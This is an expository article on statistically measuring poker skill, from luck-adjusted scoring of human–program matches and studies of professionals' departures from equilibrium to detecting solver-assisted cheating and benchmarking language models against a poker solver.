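AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, adjusts each hand's result for luck. It needs a rough estimate of how much every position is worth. Whenever the dealer turns a card, it adds a correction to the result:

correction = average estimated value over all possible cards − estimated value after the actual card

Suppose a player is all-in for a pot of 100 chips with one card to come and has an 80 percent chance of winning. The true value of the position is 80 chips, but the player collects either 100 or nothing. A crude estimate might value the position at 60 chips after a winning card and 10 after a losing one. The average estimate before the card is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 chips.

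| Card | Chance | Chips collected | Correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 80% | 100 | 50 − 60 = −10 | 90 |
| Losing | 20% | 0 | 50 − 10 = +40 | 40 |

The adjusted results still average 80, even though both estimates were far off, because the corrections average zero for any fixed set of estimates. The adjustment also halves the standard deviation. Better estimates would reduce it further, and with estimates of 100 and 0, both adjusted results would be 80.

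AIVAT applies the same kind of correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. If a program bluffs 30 percent of the time in some spot, AIVAT removes the luck of whether it bluffed this time. AIVAT also averages over all the hands the program could have held after the same betting, weighted by their likelihood. This is valid because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and so would have acted the same way against any of those hands.

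In Burch and colleagues' no-limit test, these adjustments cut the standard deviation from 130 to about 40 bb per 100 hands. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so about 26,000 hands with the adjustments would give the same precision as 270,000 without them.

Most of this gain depends on knowing one player's strategy. In an ordinary game between people, analysts can correct only for the luck of the cards. An older method that does this reduced the standard deviation by 18 percent in the same test, so a player would still need about two-thirds as many hands as with no correction.

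Analysts must also choose the value estimates before anyone sees the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) show why. They took the 10,000 published hands that Pluribus played against groups of five professionals and chose the estimates that made the adjusted results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. By choosing other estimates, they could also get overwhelming evidence from the same hands that Pluribus had won or that it had lost.

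Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. That analysis shows how much can depend on the adjustment, since Pluribus actually lost chips over those hands. They also propose giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates, which reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43 percent but can introduce bias.

### Professionals against DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, which recomputes its strategy at each decision, played 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks, but only 11 did. They offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the three best players who finished.

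Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 mbb per hand in chips, with a 95 percent margin of error of 220. The AIVAT estimate was 486, with a margin of 40. Reaching that precision from the chip count alone would have taken about 30 times as many hands. AIVAT's value estimates came from DeepStack's own networks, which the team had trained before the match.

The adjustment matters even more for individual players. These are five of the 11 who finished, with DeepStack's winnings in mbb per hand:

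| Opponent | In chips | Adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

Sturc, Voloshin and Lesnoy all finished ahead in chips, but the adjusted figures suggest that all three played worse than DeepStack. Laak probably played better than Lesnoy, despite losing a great many chips. DeepStack's advantage was statistically significant against every player who completed the match except Sturc.

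An average loss of 486 mbb per hand is about two-thirds of what a player loses by always folding. Good professionals are probably stronger than this figure suggests. The 11 finishers lost an average of 394 mbb per hand, so the other 22 lost about 740. Players who were losing badly had little reason to continue, because only the top three won anything. Most professionals also don't specialize in heads-up play with 200 big blinds.

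In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe testing their program Libratus against four specialists in that game. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017. They shared $200,000, of which each was guaranteed $20,000. The other $120,000 was divided according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four, which gave them a reason to try hard throughout.

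Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, or 14.7 bb/100, and beat all four opponents individually. The reported p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of about 4 bb/100, so the true margin could plausibly have been from 7 to 23 bb/100. This calculation treats the hands as independent and identically distributed, which is only approximately true because Libratus added responses to its opponents' favourite bet sizes overnight and people change how they play over 20 days.

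Even at the low end of that range, specialists lost more to a near-equilibrium strategy than a strong professional usually wins from other people. Libratus did little to exploit its opponents, so their losses must have come largely from EV mistakes. The match doesn't show how much more they would have lost to a program that also exploited frequency mistakes.

### Experienced players in the laboratory

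Frequency mistakes are easier to study in a game with only a few decisions. In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) compared 34 students who played online poker with 42 who had no poker experience. The experienced group had played for more than four years on average. Each student played up to 200 hands against one opponent from the same group, swapping seats after every hand. Each player's chance of winning $50 equaled their share of the chips at the end.

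The deck has one ace and three kings, and each player gets one card. The small blind posts one chip and the big blind two. The small blind either folds or bets three more chips, and the big blind can then fold or call for two more. An ace wins the pot, and two kings split it.

A player with an ace should always bet or call, so the only difficult decisions are with a king. A big blind who calls with a king loses two chips against an ace and gains two against another king. The call breaks even if half the small blind's bets are made with kings, which happens when the small blind bets with half of their kings. The small blind's bet with a king breaks even when the big blind calls with three-quarters of their kings.

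| | Small blind bets a king | Big blind calls with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Experienced players, first 100 hands | 65.5% | 73.3% |
| Experienced players, last 100 hands | 65.7% | 75.3% |
| Novices, first 100 hands | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| Novices, last 100 hands | 65.3% | 77.0% |

The experienced players started closer to equilibrium, but after 100 hands of practice the novices' averages were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Both groups still bluffed too much.

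The averages also hide large differences between players. For the last 100 hands, a statistical test rejected the equilibrium betting rate for 19 of the 34 experienced players and 30 of the 42 novices. It rejected the equilibrium calling rate for 15 experienced players and 24 novices. If everyone had been playing the equilibrium strategy, the test would have rejected each rate for about two players in each group. So the experienced players' average calling rate was very close to equilibrium, but many of them called much too often or too rarely.

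The three measures rate these players very differently. Against an equilibrium opponent, all the betting and calling rates in the table earn the same, so a solver would show no EV loss. The only EV mistakes with an ace were nine folds by four of the novices. The excessive bluffing does increase exploitability. A small blind who bets 65.6 percent of kings, the experienced group's overall rate, loses about 0.04 chips per hand to an opponent who always calls. Betting too few kings by the same margin would lose three times as much.

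Equilibrium play is not necessarily the best response to opponents who depart from equilibrium. Experienced players in the big blind called at almost exactly the equilibrium rate, but they would have won about 0.04 chips more per hand by always calling, because their opponents bluffed too much. One of them did always call, against an opponent who bet too often. This counts as a departure from equilibrium in the test, but Van Essen and Wooders point out that it was the best response.

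Even in this tiny game, exploitability is hard to measure from a short record. The small blind gets only about 37 kings in 100 hands, and a player whose strategy is to bet half of them will usually bet a few more or fewer. Treating the observed rate as the player's strategy would make this equilibrium player look exploitable by about 0.03 chips per hand. Full hold'em has far more decisions, so a record of the same length contains far fewer examples of each.

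Van Essen and Wooders designed their game to resemble poker. They note that even professional poker players had not played equilibrium strategies in an earlier experiment with an abstract game. The familiar setting may have helped people use what they knew, but it also brought out their habits. Online hand histories were available for some of the experienced players, and those who bet aggressively online also did so in the experiment.

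### High-stakes professionals on video

Televised tournaments show every player's cards, including folded hands, so anyone can check the play against a solver. Franssila's (2024) master's thesis at the University of Vaasa, *Peliteoreettinen optimipokeri ja sen toteutuminen käytännössä*, used broadcasts of four Triton invitationals with entry fees of $200,000 to $250,000. About half the players in these events are leading professionals, and the rest are invited guests, many of them amateurs.

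Franssila compared 247 hands with GTO Wizard's solutions. Before the flop, a decision counted as a departure if it lost at least 0.03 big blinds. On later rounds, it counted only if it lost at least 0.02 big blinds and the solution never included that action. A loss above 0.2 big blinds counted as large.

| | Professionals | Amateurs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All departures | 53 | 95 | 148 |
| Large departures | 21 | 42 | 63 |

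On the river, players departed from the solver's strategy in 27 of 42 situations. Franssila had expected top professionals to make very few large errors, and these figures are clear evidence against that. They are weaker evidence about the gap between the groups, because the results don't give the number of decisions each group faced. The sample is also small, and the professionals came from a small circle who often meet.

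The number of departures is a poor guide to how much they lost in total. If each one lost only the minimum for its category, the 148 would lose about 14 big blinds in total. One fold by Stephen Chidwick lost about nine by the solver's estimate. He held a queen and a jack, the shared cards were ace, jack, king, four and queen, and Nick Petrangelo bet the pot. Any ten would have given Petrangelo a straight. The solver always calls, and Franssila found that calling would still gain about three big blinds if Petrangelo bluffed only half as often as he should.

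Chidwick's fold turned out to be right. That alone doesn't justify it, but he may have had good reasons to fold. The first day, when professionals played only each other, was almost over. A losing call would have left him with about ten big blinds for the second day, when he would face weaker opponents. The solver's EV doesn't include the value of having chips for those later games. Players also had only 30 seconds for each decision, plus a limited number of extensions.

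Franssila cautions that many of the departures were probably deliberate attempts to exploit an opponent. The thesis therefore measures how often strong players depart from a solver's strategy, not how often they make mistakes.

A separate part of the thesis tests for frequency mistakes. It covers 256 decisions in which the solver mixes a passive action, such as checking, with a more aggressive one. The professionals chose the passive action 74 times out of 128, and the amateurs 64 times out of 128. The solver's frequencies implied about 69 for each group, so luck could explain both differences. After 87 decisions, the professionals had looked too aggressive. As with the callers in the laboratory, a group average close to the solver's may hide players who are far off in opposite directions.

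### Larger records of human play

Franssila reports a much larger comparison by the professional player Saulo Costa. Costa compared 1.5 million hands played by 15 leading professionals, who won $8 million in them, with 600,000 hands that six solver-based programs played against each other. Costa sent the results to subscribers in January 2024 while promoting a poker course, so they deserve caution despite the large sample.

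| On the flop | Professionals | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | 73% | 62% |
| Fold after betting and facing a raise | 43% | 33% |

Costa takes the differences as evidence that even the best players are exploitable. But both may come from the same habit. The professionals bet with 73 percent of hands and would continue against a raise with 57 percent of those, or about 42 percent of all hands. The programs bet with 62 percent and would continue with 67 percent of those, which is also about 42 percent of all hands. If raises are equally likely against every betting hand, the professionals continue with the right number of hands but add bets with hands that they fold to a raise. An opponent could exploit this by raising more often. If most opponents don't, the extra bets may have helped these players win $8 million.

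Researchers have used other large datasets to study different questions. *Skewness Preferences* (2024) analyses 4,450,585 choices in online poker between a safe option and a gamble with known odds. Players strongly preferred gambles that offered a small chance of a large win, especially if they were experienced but unsuccessful. This preference could help explain some costly decisions, but the study doesn't compare play with an equilibrium strategy. UConn Today's *Poker Has a ‘Tell’ About Strategic Thinkers* describes research on people who had played at least 100 hands, which found that experts use uncertainty to conceal their intentions. A balanced strategy should do the same, but this finding doesn't show how exploitable the experts' play is.

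The evidence that solvers changed how people play is mostly anecdotal. The younger players whom Frontier Economics credits with taking up equilibrium strategies also had far more practice. Annette Obrestad, who won £1 million in a tournament at 18, said she had played thousands of tournaments online, while most professionals played about 60 live ones a year. A better test would use the same solver to score hands from before and after 2015, ideally played by the same people. Franssila's results suggest that any change was incomplete, since large departures from equilibrium were still common at the highest stakes more than eight years after PioSOLVER appeared.

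### Solver-like play as evidence of cheating

Online poker sites ban players from consulting a solver during a hand. The ban became harder to enforce in 2023, when GTO Wizard introduced a program that could solve almost any situation within seconds. Franssila reports that after players complained, the company added a delay before the solution appears.

A poker site records every player's cards, so it can compare a suspect's decisions with solver output. Franssila notes that sites tend not to publish figures about cheating, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how reliable their methods are. Outsiders can still work out from the statistics of such a test where it could go wrong.

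Agreement with a pre-flop chart is very weak evidence that a player is getting help, because honest players memorize the same charts. Agreement on the river is more suspicious. In Franssila's small sample, professionals and amateurs together departed from the solver in nearly two-thirds of river situations. A player who hardly ever departs from it over thousands of hands may be extraordinarily good or getting help. Matching the solver's arbitrary choices is more suspicious still. Skill helps a player avoid actions that lose EV, but it doesn't explain why someone bets a particular hand 35 percent of the time when the frequency in another equilibrium is 60 percent.

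Measuring such frequencies requires many hands. Distinguishing a 60 percent raising rate from a 50 percent one takes about 200 observations, and a hand such as A5o comes up only once in about 110 deals. Testing one cell of the chart would take more than 20,000 hands, even if the player faced the same situation every time. Combining many cells reduces the number of hands needed, but an honest player who has studied the same vendor's charts and uses a random number generator could also match their frequencies.

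False accusations are a serious risk because most players are honest. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 regular players use a solver during play, and a test catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. The test would flag 90 cheats and 99 honest players. It would also be more likely to flag the honest players who have studied hardest, because they play most like a solver.

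A stricter threshold for flagging players protects honest ones but makes it easier for careful cheats to escape. Someone who consults a solver only in the largest pots may play 95 percent of hands unaided, so their overall agreement with the solver will look ordinary. A site can look for this by comparing the player's EV losses in large and small pots. But honest players also think harder when more money is at stake, so the site needs to compare the suspect with other strong players in pots of the same size.

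## Judging AI systems against equilibrium

A language model can play thousands of hands, so researchers can measure its play more easily than a person's. Poker suits such tests because the model has to reason about cards it can't see. In heads-up play, a near-equilibrium opponent can also serve as a fixed standard, and the score is a number of chips, so nobody has to grade the answers. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind added poker to the platform, which began with chess, because real-world decisions are rarely made with complete information.

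Specialized programs such as Pluribus had beaten professionals by 2019. *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, a 2025 essay on Nate Silver's website, argues that a good strategy would reveal more about general intelligence if it came from a model not designed for poker. At the time, OpenAI's o3 got almost everything wrong when asked to simulate a single hand.

### Matching a solver's answers

The quickest test is to show a model a situation and compare its answer with a solver's. *PokerBench* (2025) does this with 11,000 solved situations, so developers can check a model during training without having it play tens of thousands of hands. GPT-4 chose the right action 53.55 percent of the time. When models played each other, those with higher scores tended to win more.

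An answer key with one correct action per question handles mixed strategies badly. Suppose the solver raises a hand 60 percent of the time and folds it otherwise, and the key accepts only a raise. A model that always raises gets full marks, while a perfect equilibrium player is marked right only 60 percent of the time. Counting correct answers also gives a mistake that costs a hundredth of a big blind the same weight as folding a pair of aces. Provost and colleagues also object that the hand-picked situations don't cover everything that comes up in play.

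In August 2026 Wang and colleagues published a test in which models must give the probability of each action, for decisions after the flop with two players left. Without help, eight configurations of recent models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, missed the solver's frequencies by an average of 21.1 percentage points per action. Their most likely action matched the solver's 57.2 percent of the time. More reasoning didn't help, and GPT-5.5's error rose from 15.8 points at its low reasoning setting to 18.6 at its high one.

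This is a better test of mixing, but it doesn't measure how much expected value the errors lose. Two exact equilibria can have very different frequencies for the same hand, so a model could be 20 percentage points away from one solver's answer and still be playing correctly.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

The GTO Wizard Benchmark, published by Provost and colleagues in March 2026, had each model play 5,000 heads-up hands against the company's own program, GTO Wizard AI. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. At each decision, the model received a text description of its cards, the stacks and the betting so far, and had to reply with a legal action and a sentence or two of reasoning. It had no solver or equity calculator.

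The prompt told the model to maximize its expected value against an AI solver meant to approximate a Nash equilibrium, so it couldn't justify a strange play by assuming its opponent was weak. The main score uses AIVAT to remove most of the luck from the results.

| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error | Unadjusted result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
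| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
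| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | −159.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |

The top five scores are too close to rank with confidence. The gap between first and fifth is 6.2 bb/100, with a standard error of about 6. Provost and colleagues' summary makes the GPT-5 models look more precisely measured than the others, because it gives margins of error of one standard error for them and about two for the rest.

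The last column shows why the luck adjustment is necessary. GPT-5.4 finished about 1,450 big blinds ahead of GTO Wizard AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished about 1,050 ahead, but both were well behind after the adjustment. Without the adjustment, the test would need roughly ten times as many hands for the same precision. GPT-5.4's run at extra high reasoning already cost $1,915 and took 636 hours, or nearly eight minutes a hand.

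Always folding loses less than the usual 75 bb/100 because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first or lets the other player see more cards for free. Grok 4 lost about as much as always folding would, and GPT-4 lost more than twice as much. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning and 17.8 with it. For GPT-5.3, moving from high to extra high reasoning raised the cost from $288 to $1,041 without clearly improving its results.

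### What the models' pre-flop charts showed

Provost and colleagues also drew the models' pre-flop charts. As the small blind, GPT-5.3 raised and folded at the wrong frequencies. As the big blind facing a raise, it re-raised only with the very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold most hands to a re-raise and bet more aggressively after a call, because GPT-5.3 rarely called with a premium hand.

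The models also mixed actions much less than GTO Wizard AI did. Provost and colleagues attribute this to the models reasoning about one hand at a time instead of the whole range. But the prompt may be partly responsible. Against a fixed equilibrium opponent, all the actions in a mixture have the same expected value, so a model asked only to maximize its expected value gains nothing by randomizing. A fairer test of whether a model can mix would ask it for a strategy that an informed opponent couldn't exploit. The errors in Wang and colleagues' test are stronger evidence of a real weakness, because those models had to give frequencies.

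Single cells in these charts may be unreliable. If the charts come only from the benchmark hands, each model made about 2,500 opening decisions, or about eight for each suited hand type. This sample is enough to notice a general lack of mixing, but not to tell a 50 percent raising rate from a 70 percent one in a single cell.

A more basic problem is that the models sometimes misread their cards. In about 2 percent of hands, GPT-5.3 mistook offsuit cards for suited ones or the reverse, mostly before the flop, and the error then carried through the rest of the hand. For example, it described the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Q9s", where the "s" means suited.

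The notation may explain some of these errors. That hand appears in the prompt as "Qd9s", where the final "s" stands for spades. The second card is a spade in all five examples of this mistake that Provost and colleagues print. The probability of that happening by chance is about one in a thousand, although they may not have picked the examples at random. Writing the suits out in full would be an easy way to test this explanation.

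These mix-ups can account for only a small part of the losses. Even if each one cost a whole big blind on average, together they would explain only 2 of the 16 bb/100 that GPT-5.3 lost. Some models made worse errors. When the shared cards included three fives, GPT-4 concluded that both players had five of a kind. *PokerSkill*, a May 2026 research paper (not the software vendor of the same name), gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a full house but described its hand as king-queen with no pair.

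### What the opponent can and cannot detect

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to the player it faces, so the benchmark detects only EV mistakes, as Provost and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that the models are highly exploitable but have not measured how exploitable they are. They would like to add an opponent that adapts, because its winnings would give a lower bound on a model's exploitability, as the local best response test does for poker programs.

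The company is also testing other systems against its own product, GTO Wizard AI, and benefits commercially if that product looks unbeatable. Its main evidence for the program's strength is a 2022 match in which GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. That margin is too large to be luck, but Slumbot's 2016 version was highly exploitable. Because GTO Wizard AI is proprietary, outsiders can't inspect its strategy to check the claim that its exploitability is close to zero.

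Researchers can, however, request access and play against it. *PokerSkill* reports matches from April and May 2026 in which GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.8. On the benchmark's undated public leaderboard page, Provost and colleagues state that no major language model has won, but the results table reads only "Coming soon". The scores here date from May 2026 or earlier. Losses by OpenAI's models had fallen from 136.2 to 13.2 bb/100 in about three years, so models from late 2026 may well do better.

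GPT-5.5's loss is close to the 14.7 bb/100 that four heads-up specialists lost to Libratus in 2017. The similar losses don't show that GPT-5.5 plays as well as the specialists did, because they faced different programs. A direct comparison would require specialists to play GTO Wizard AI under the same rules.

### Letting a model call a solver

Giving a model a solver can improve its play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first examined how models fail without one. Some misjudged their cards. GPT-4o, for example, rated king-ten weak enough to fold, although the hand had about 60 percent equity. Others reasoned well but did not act on their reasoning, such as a small version of Qwen2.5 that raised with ten-three after concluding that it should fold.

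Their system, ToolPoker, uses a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model sends the situation to a program that returns the solver's action, equities and ranges. The model then writes an explanation and gives its answer. It was trained first on worked examples, then with rewards for matching the solver's action, using the right format and calling the program successfully.

Dai and colleagues tested it on Leduc hold'em and heads-up limit hold'em. For each opponent, they dealt 50 hands and played each one from both seats. The big blind was two chips. These are the total results, in chips, against the opponent closest to equilibrium in each game:

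| Version of the model | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained on solver data, no solver calls | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker, with solver calls | −3.0 | −5.0 |

A hundred hands is a very small sample. Luck alone would typically move the total by about 100 chips, assuming the standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand that Bowling and colleagues used for limit hold'em, though playing each deal from both seats reduces this. Dai and colleagues blame ToolPoker's small remaining losses on occasional failed tool calls, but luck could explain losses that small. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the original model lost to all four opponents in both games, while ToolPoker beat three of the four in each.

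Almost all of this gain comes from the solver. The model has learned when to call the solver, how to phrase the query and how to explain the output, but the solver chooses the action. The version without solver calls is a better test of what the model itself learned, and it still lost to all eight opponents.

### Giving a model written advice

*PokerSkill* gives models expert advice. Ordinary code reads the cards and betting, classifies the situation and adds the relevant advice to the prompt. Before the flop, the advice is one of 12 tables of frequencies for 200-big-blind stacks. On later rounds, the code sorts hands into 23 classes and recognizes about 60 betting patterns. It also sets a budget for how much betting the model can make or face with each hand. The model then chooses from a short list of reasonable actions.

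All the results are against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026, except for the unaided Claude Opus 4.6 score from the March benchmark. They are in bb/100, with one standard error:

| Player | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules alone, no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

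The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are each more than twice their standard error, but the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

The paper's title says that models can play at expert level "without Training or Solvers". No solver runs during play, but the experts who wrote the advice had learned from solvers. Before the flop, the model mostly looks up its play in tables that reflect those experts' knowledge of equilibrium strategy.

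The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 did without them, so they contain a lot of poker knowledge. GPT-5.5 with the advice did 7.5 bb/100 better than the rules alone, with a standard error of 2.8. This is the paper's best evidence that a model's own judgement adds something. But the version without a model took the first action on its list, and a better rule for choosing might have closed part of the gap. The two Claude models didn't clearly beat the rules alone.

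All the advised models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did in 2022, but this doesn't mean they would beat Slumbot. The two results come from different matches, possibly against different versions of GTO Wizard AI. Results against a common opponent can mislead, as in the matches against Cepheus.

Wang and colleagues tested a narrower kind of advice, which their software derives from a solver. In one example, a player with ten-nine on a flop of eight, six and five faces a raise. An unaided model correctly identified that a seven would complete a straight but mostly folded, whereas the solver never folds there. After the software supplied a written comparison with jack-four, a hand that needs the same card but that the solver does fold, GPT-5.5 moved towards the solver's mixture of calls and raises.

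Across the eight configurations, such comparisons cut the average error from 21.1 to 10.0 points and raised agreement on the most likely action from 57.2 to 76.1 percent. Giving the models the solver-derived numbers without a comparison increased the error to 25.6 points. The models could therefore apply a written distinction to a new hand, which takes some reasoning, but couldn't work it out from the numbers. However, the software chose the comparison using the solver's answer for the test hand, which it hid from the model, so a model couldn't get the same help at a table without a solver. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't produce a standalone poker player.

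### Training a model on poker hands

*SpinGPT* (September 2025) describes a model that needs no help during play. Its developers started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it on 320,000 decisions that one of them had made as a professional player between 2018 and 2020. They then trained it on 270,000 solver hands mixed with 50,000 of the human ones.

On new hands after the flop, the final model agreed with the solver 78 percent of the time, counting bets within half a big blind of the solver's as correct. In a match of 10,000 hands with 25-big-blind stacks, it beat the version trained only on human decisions by 13.2 ± 7.2 bb/100, so the solver training clearly improved its play. But the training and the agreement score both have a weakness. The training treated the action with the highest EV as the right answer. When an equilibrium mixes several actions, their EVs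 differ only by the solver's approximation error, so the label is close to arbitrary, and training on it teaches the model not to mix.

The version trained only on human decisions also played 30,000 hands against Slumbot and won by 13.4 ± 12.9 bb/100, a 95 percent interval that barely excludes zero. To get this result, its developers had to replace every all-in with a smaller bet, because the model tended to go all-in with deep stacks. The final model has not played Slumbot.

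The knowledge comes from a solver here too, but the model has to generalize from it because no solver or table supplies the answer for a new hand. This is evidence of learning from examples, but it doesn't show that a general model could have worked out the same strategy from the rules.

### Tournaments among models

Public tournaments draw more attention than these tests. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest among nine models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Google DeepMind and Kaggle held a heads-up tournament in February 2026.

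The largest comparison is Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), last updated on December 23 of that year. It had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. Each game lasted 100 hands, and each model started with 100 big blinds. To reduce luck, the organizers reused deals with the models in different seats. GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1131.8. GPT-5.1 had placed seven positions below GPT-5.

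These ratings come from TrueSkill, which estimates each player's strength from the order in which players finish. The ratings are relative to the group, so they could stay the same if every model became equally worse at poker. If nobody went broke, a player who folded every hand would lose about 15 big blinds in a game, end with about 85, and finish ahead of everyone who had fewer.

Win rates have the same problem because one model's winnings are another's losses. In the undated web project *LLM Poker Arena*, six models played each other in heads-up matches of 1,000 hands, and GPT-5 won 143 bb/100. No professional wins at close to that rate against competent opponents. GPT-5's opponents lost almost twice as fast as they would have by folding every hand. Across all 15,000 hands, the models had to buy more chips 368 times, or about once every 41 hands.

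A tournament can also rank a player closer to equilibrium below one farther from it. In Billings and colleagues' matches, the near-equilibrium program PsOpti1 beat the adaptive Aadapti, but Aadapti averaged 95.5 bb/100 across its four opponents, while PsOpti1 averaged 37.0 across its own four. That ranking doesn't measure distance from equilibrium, though organizers who want to reward exploitation may prefer it.

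*Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has models write poker programs, which then play each other at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best, but the ranking is again relative to the other entries, and it reflects programming skill as well as strategy. A finished program can be easier to judge than a model that chooses each action as it plays. If the program's code sets explicit probabilities for every action, researchers can use a local best response test to find a lower bound on its exploitability.
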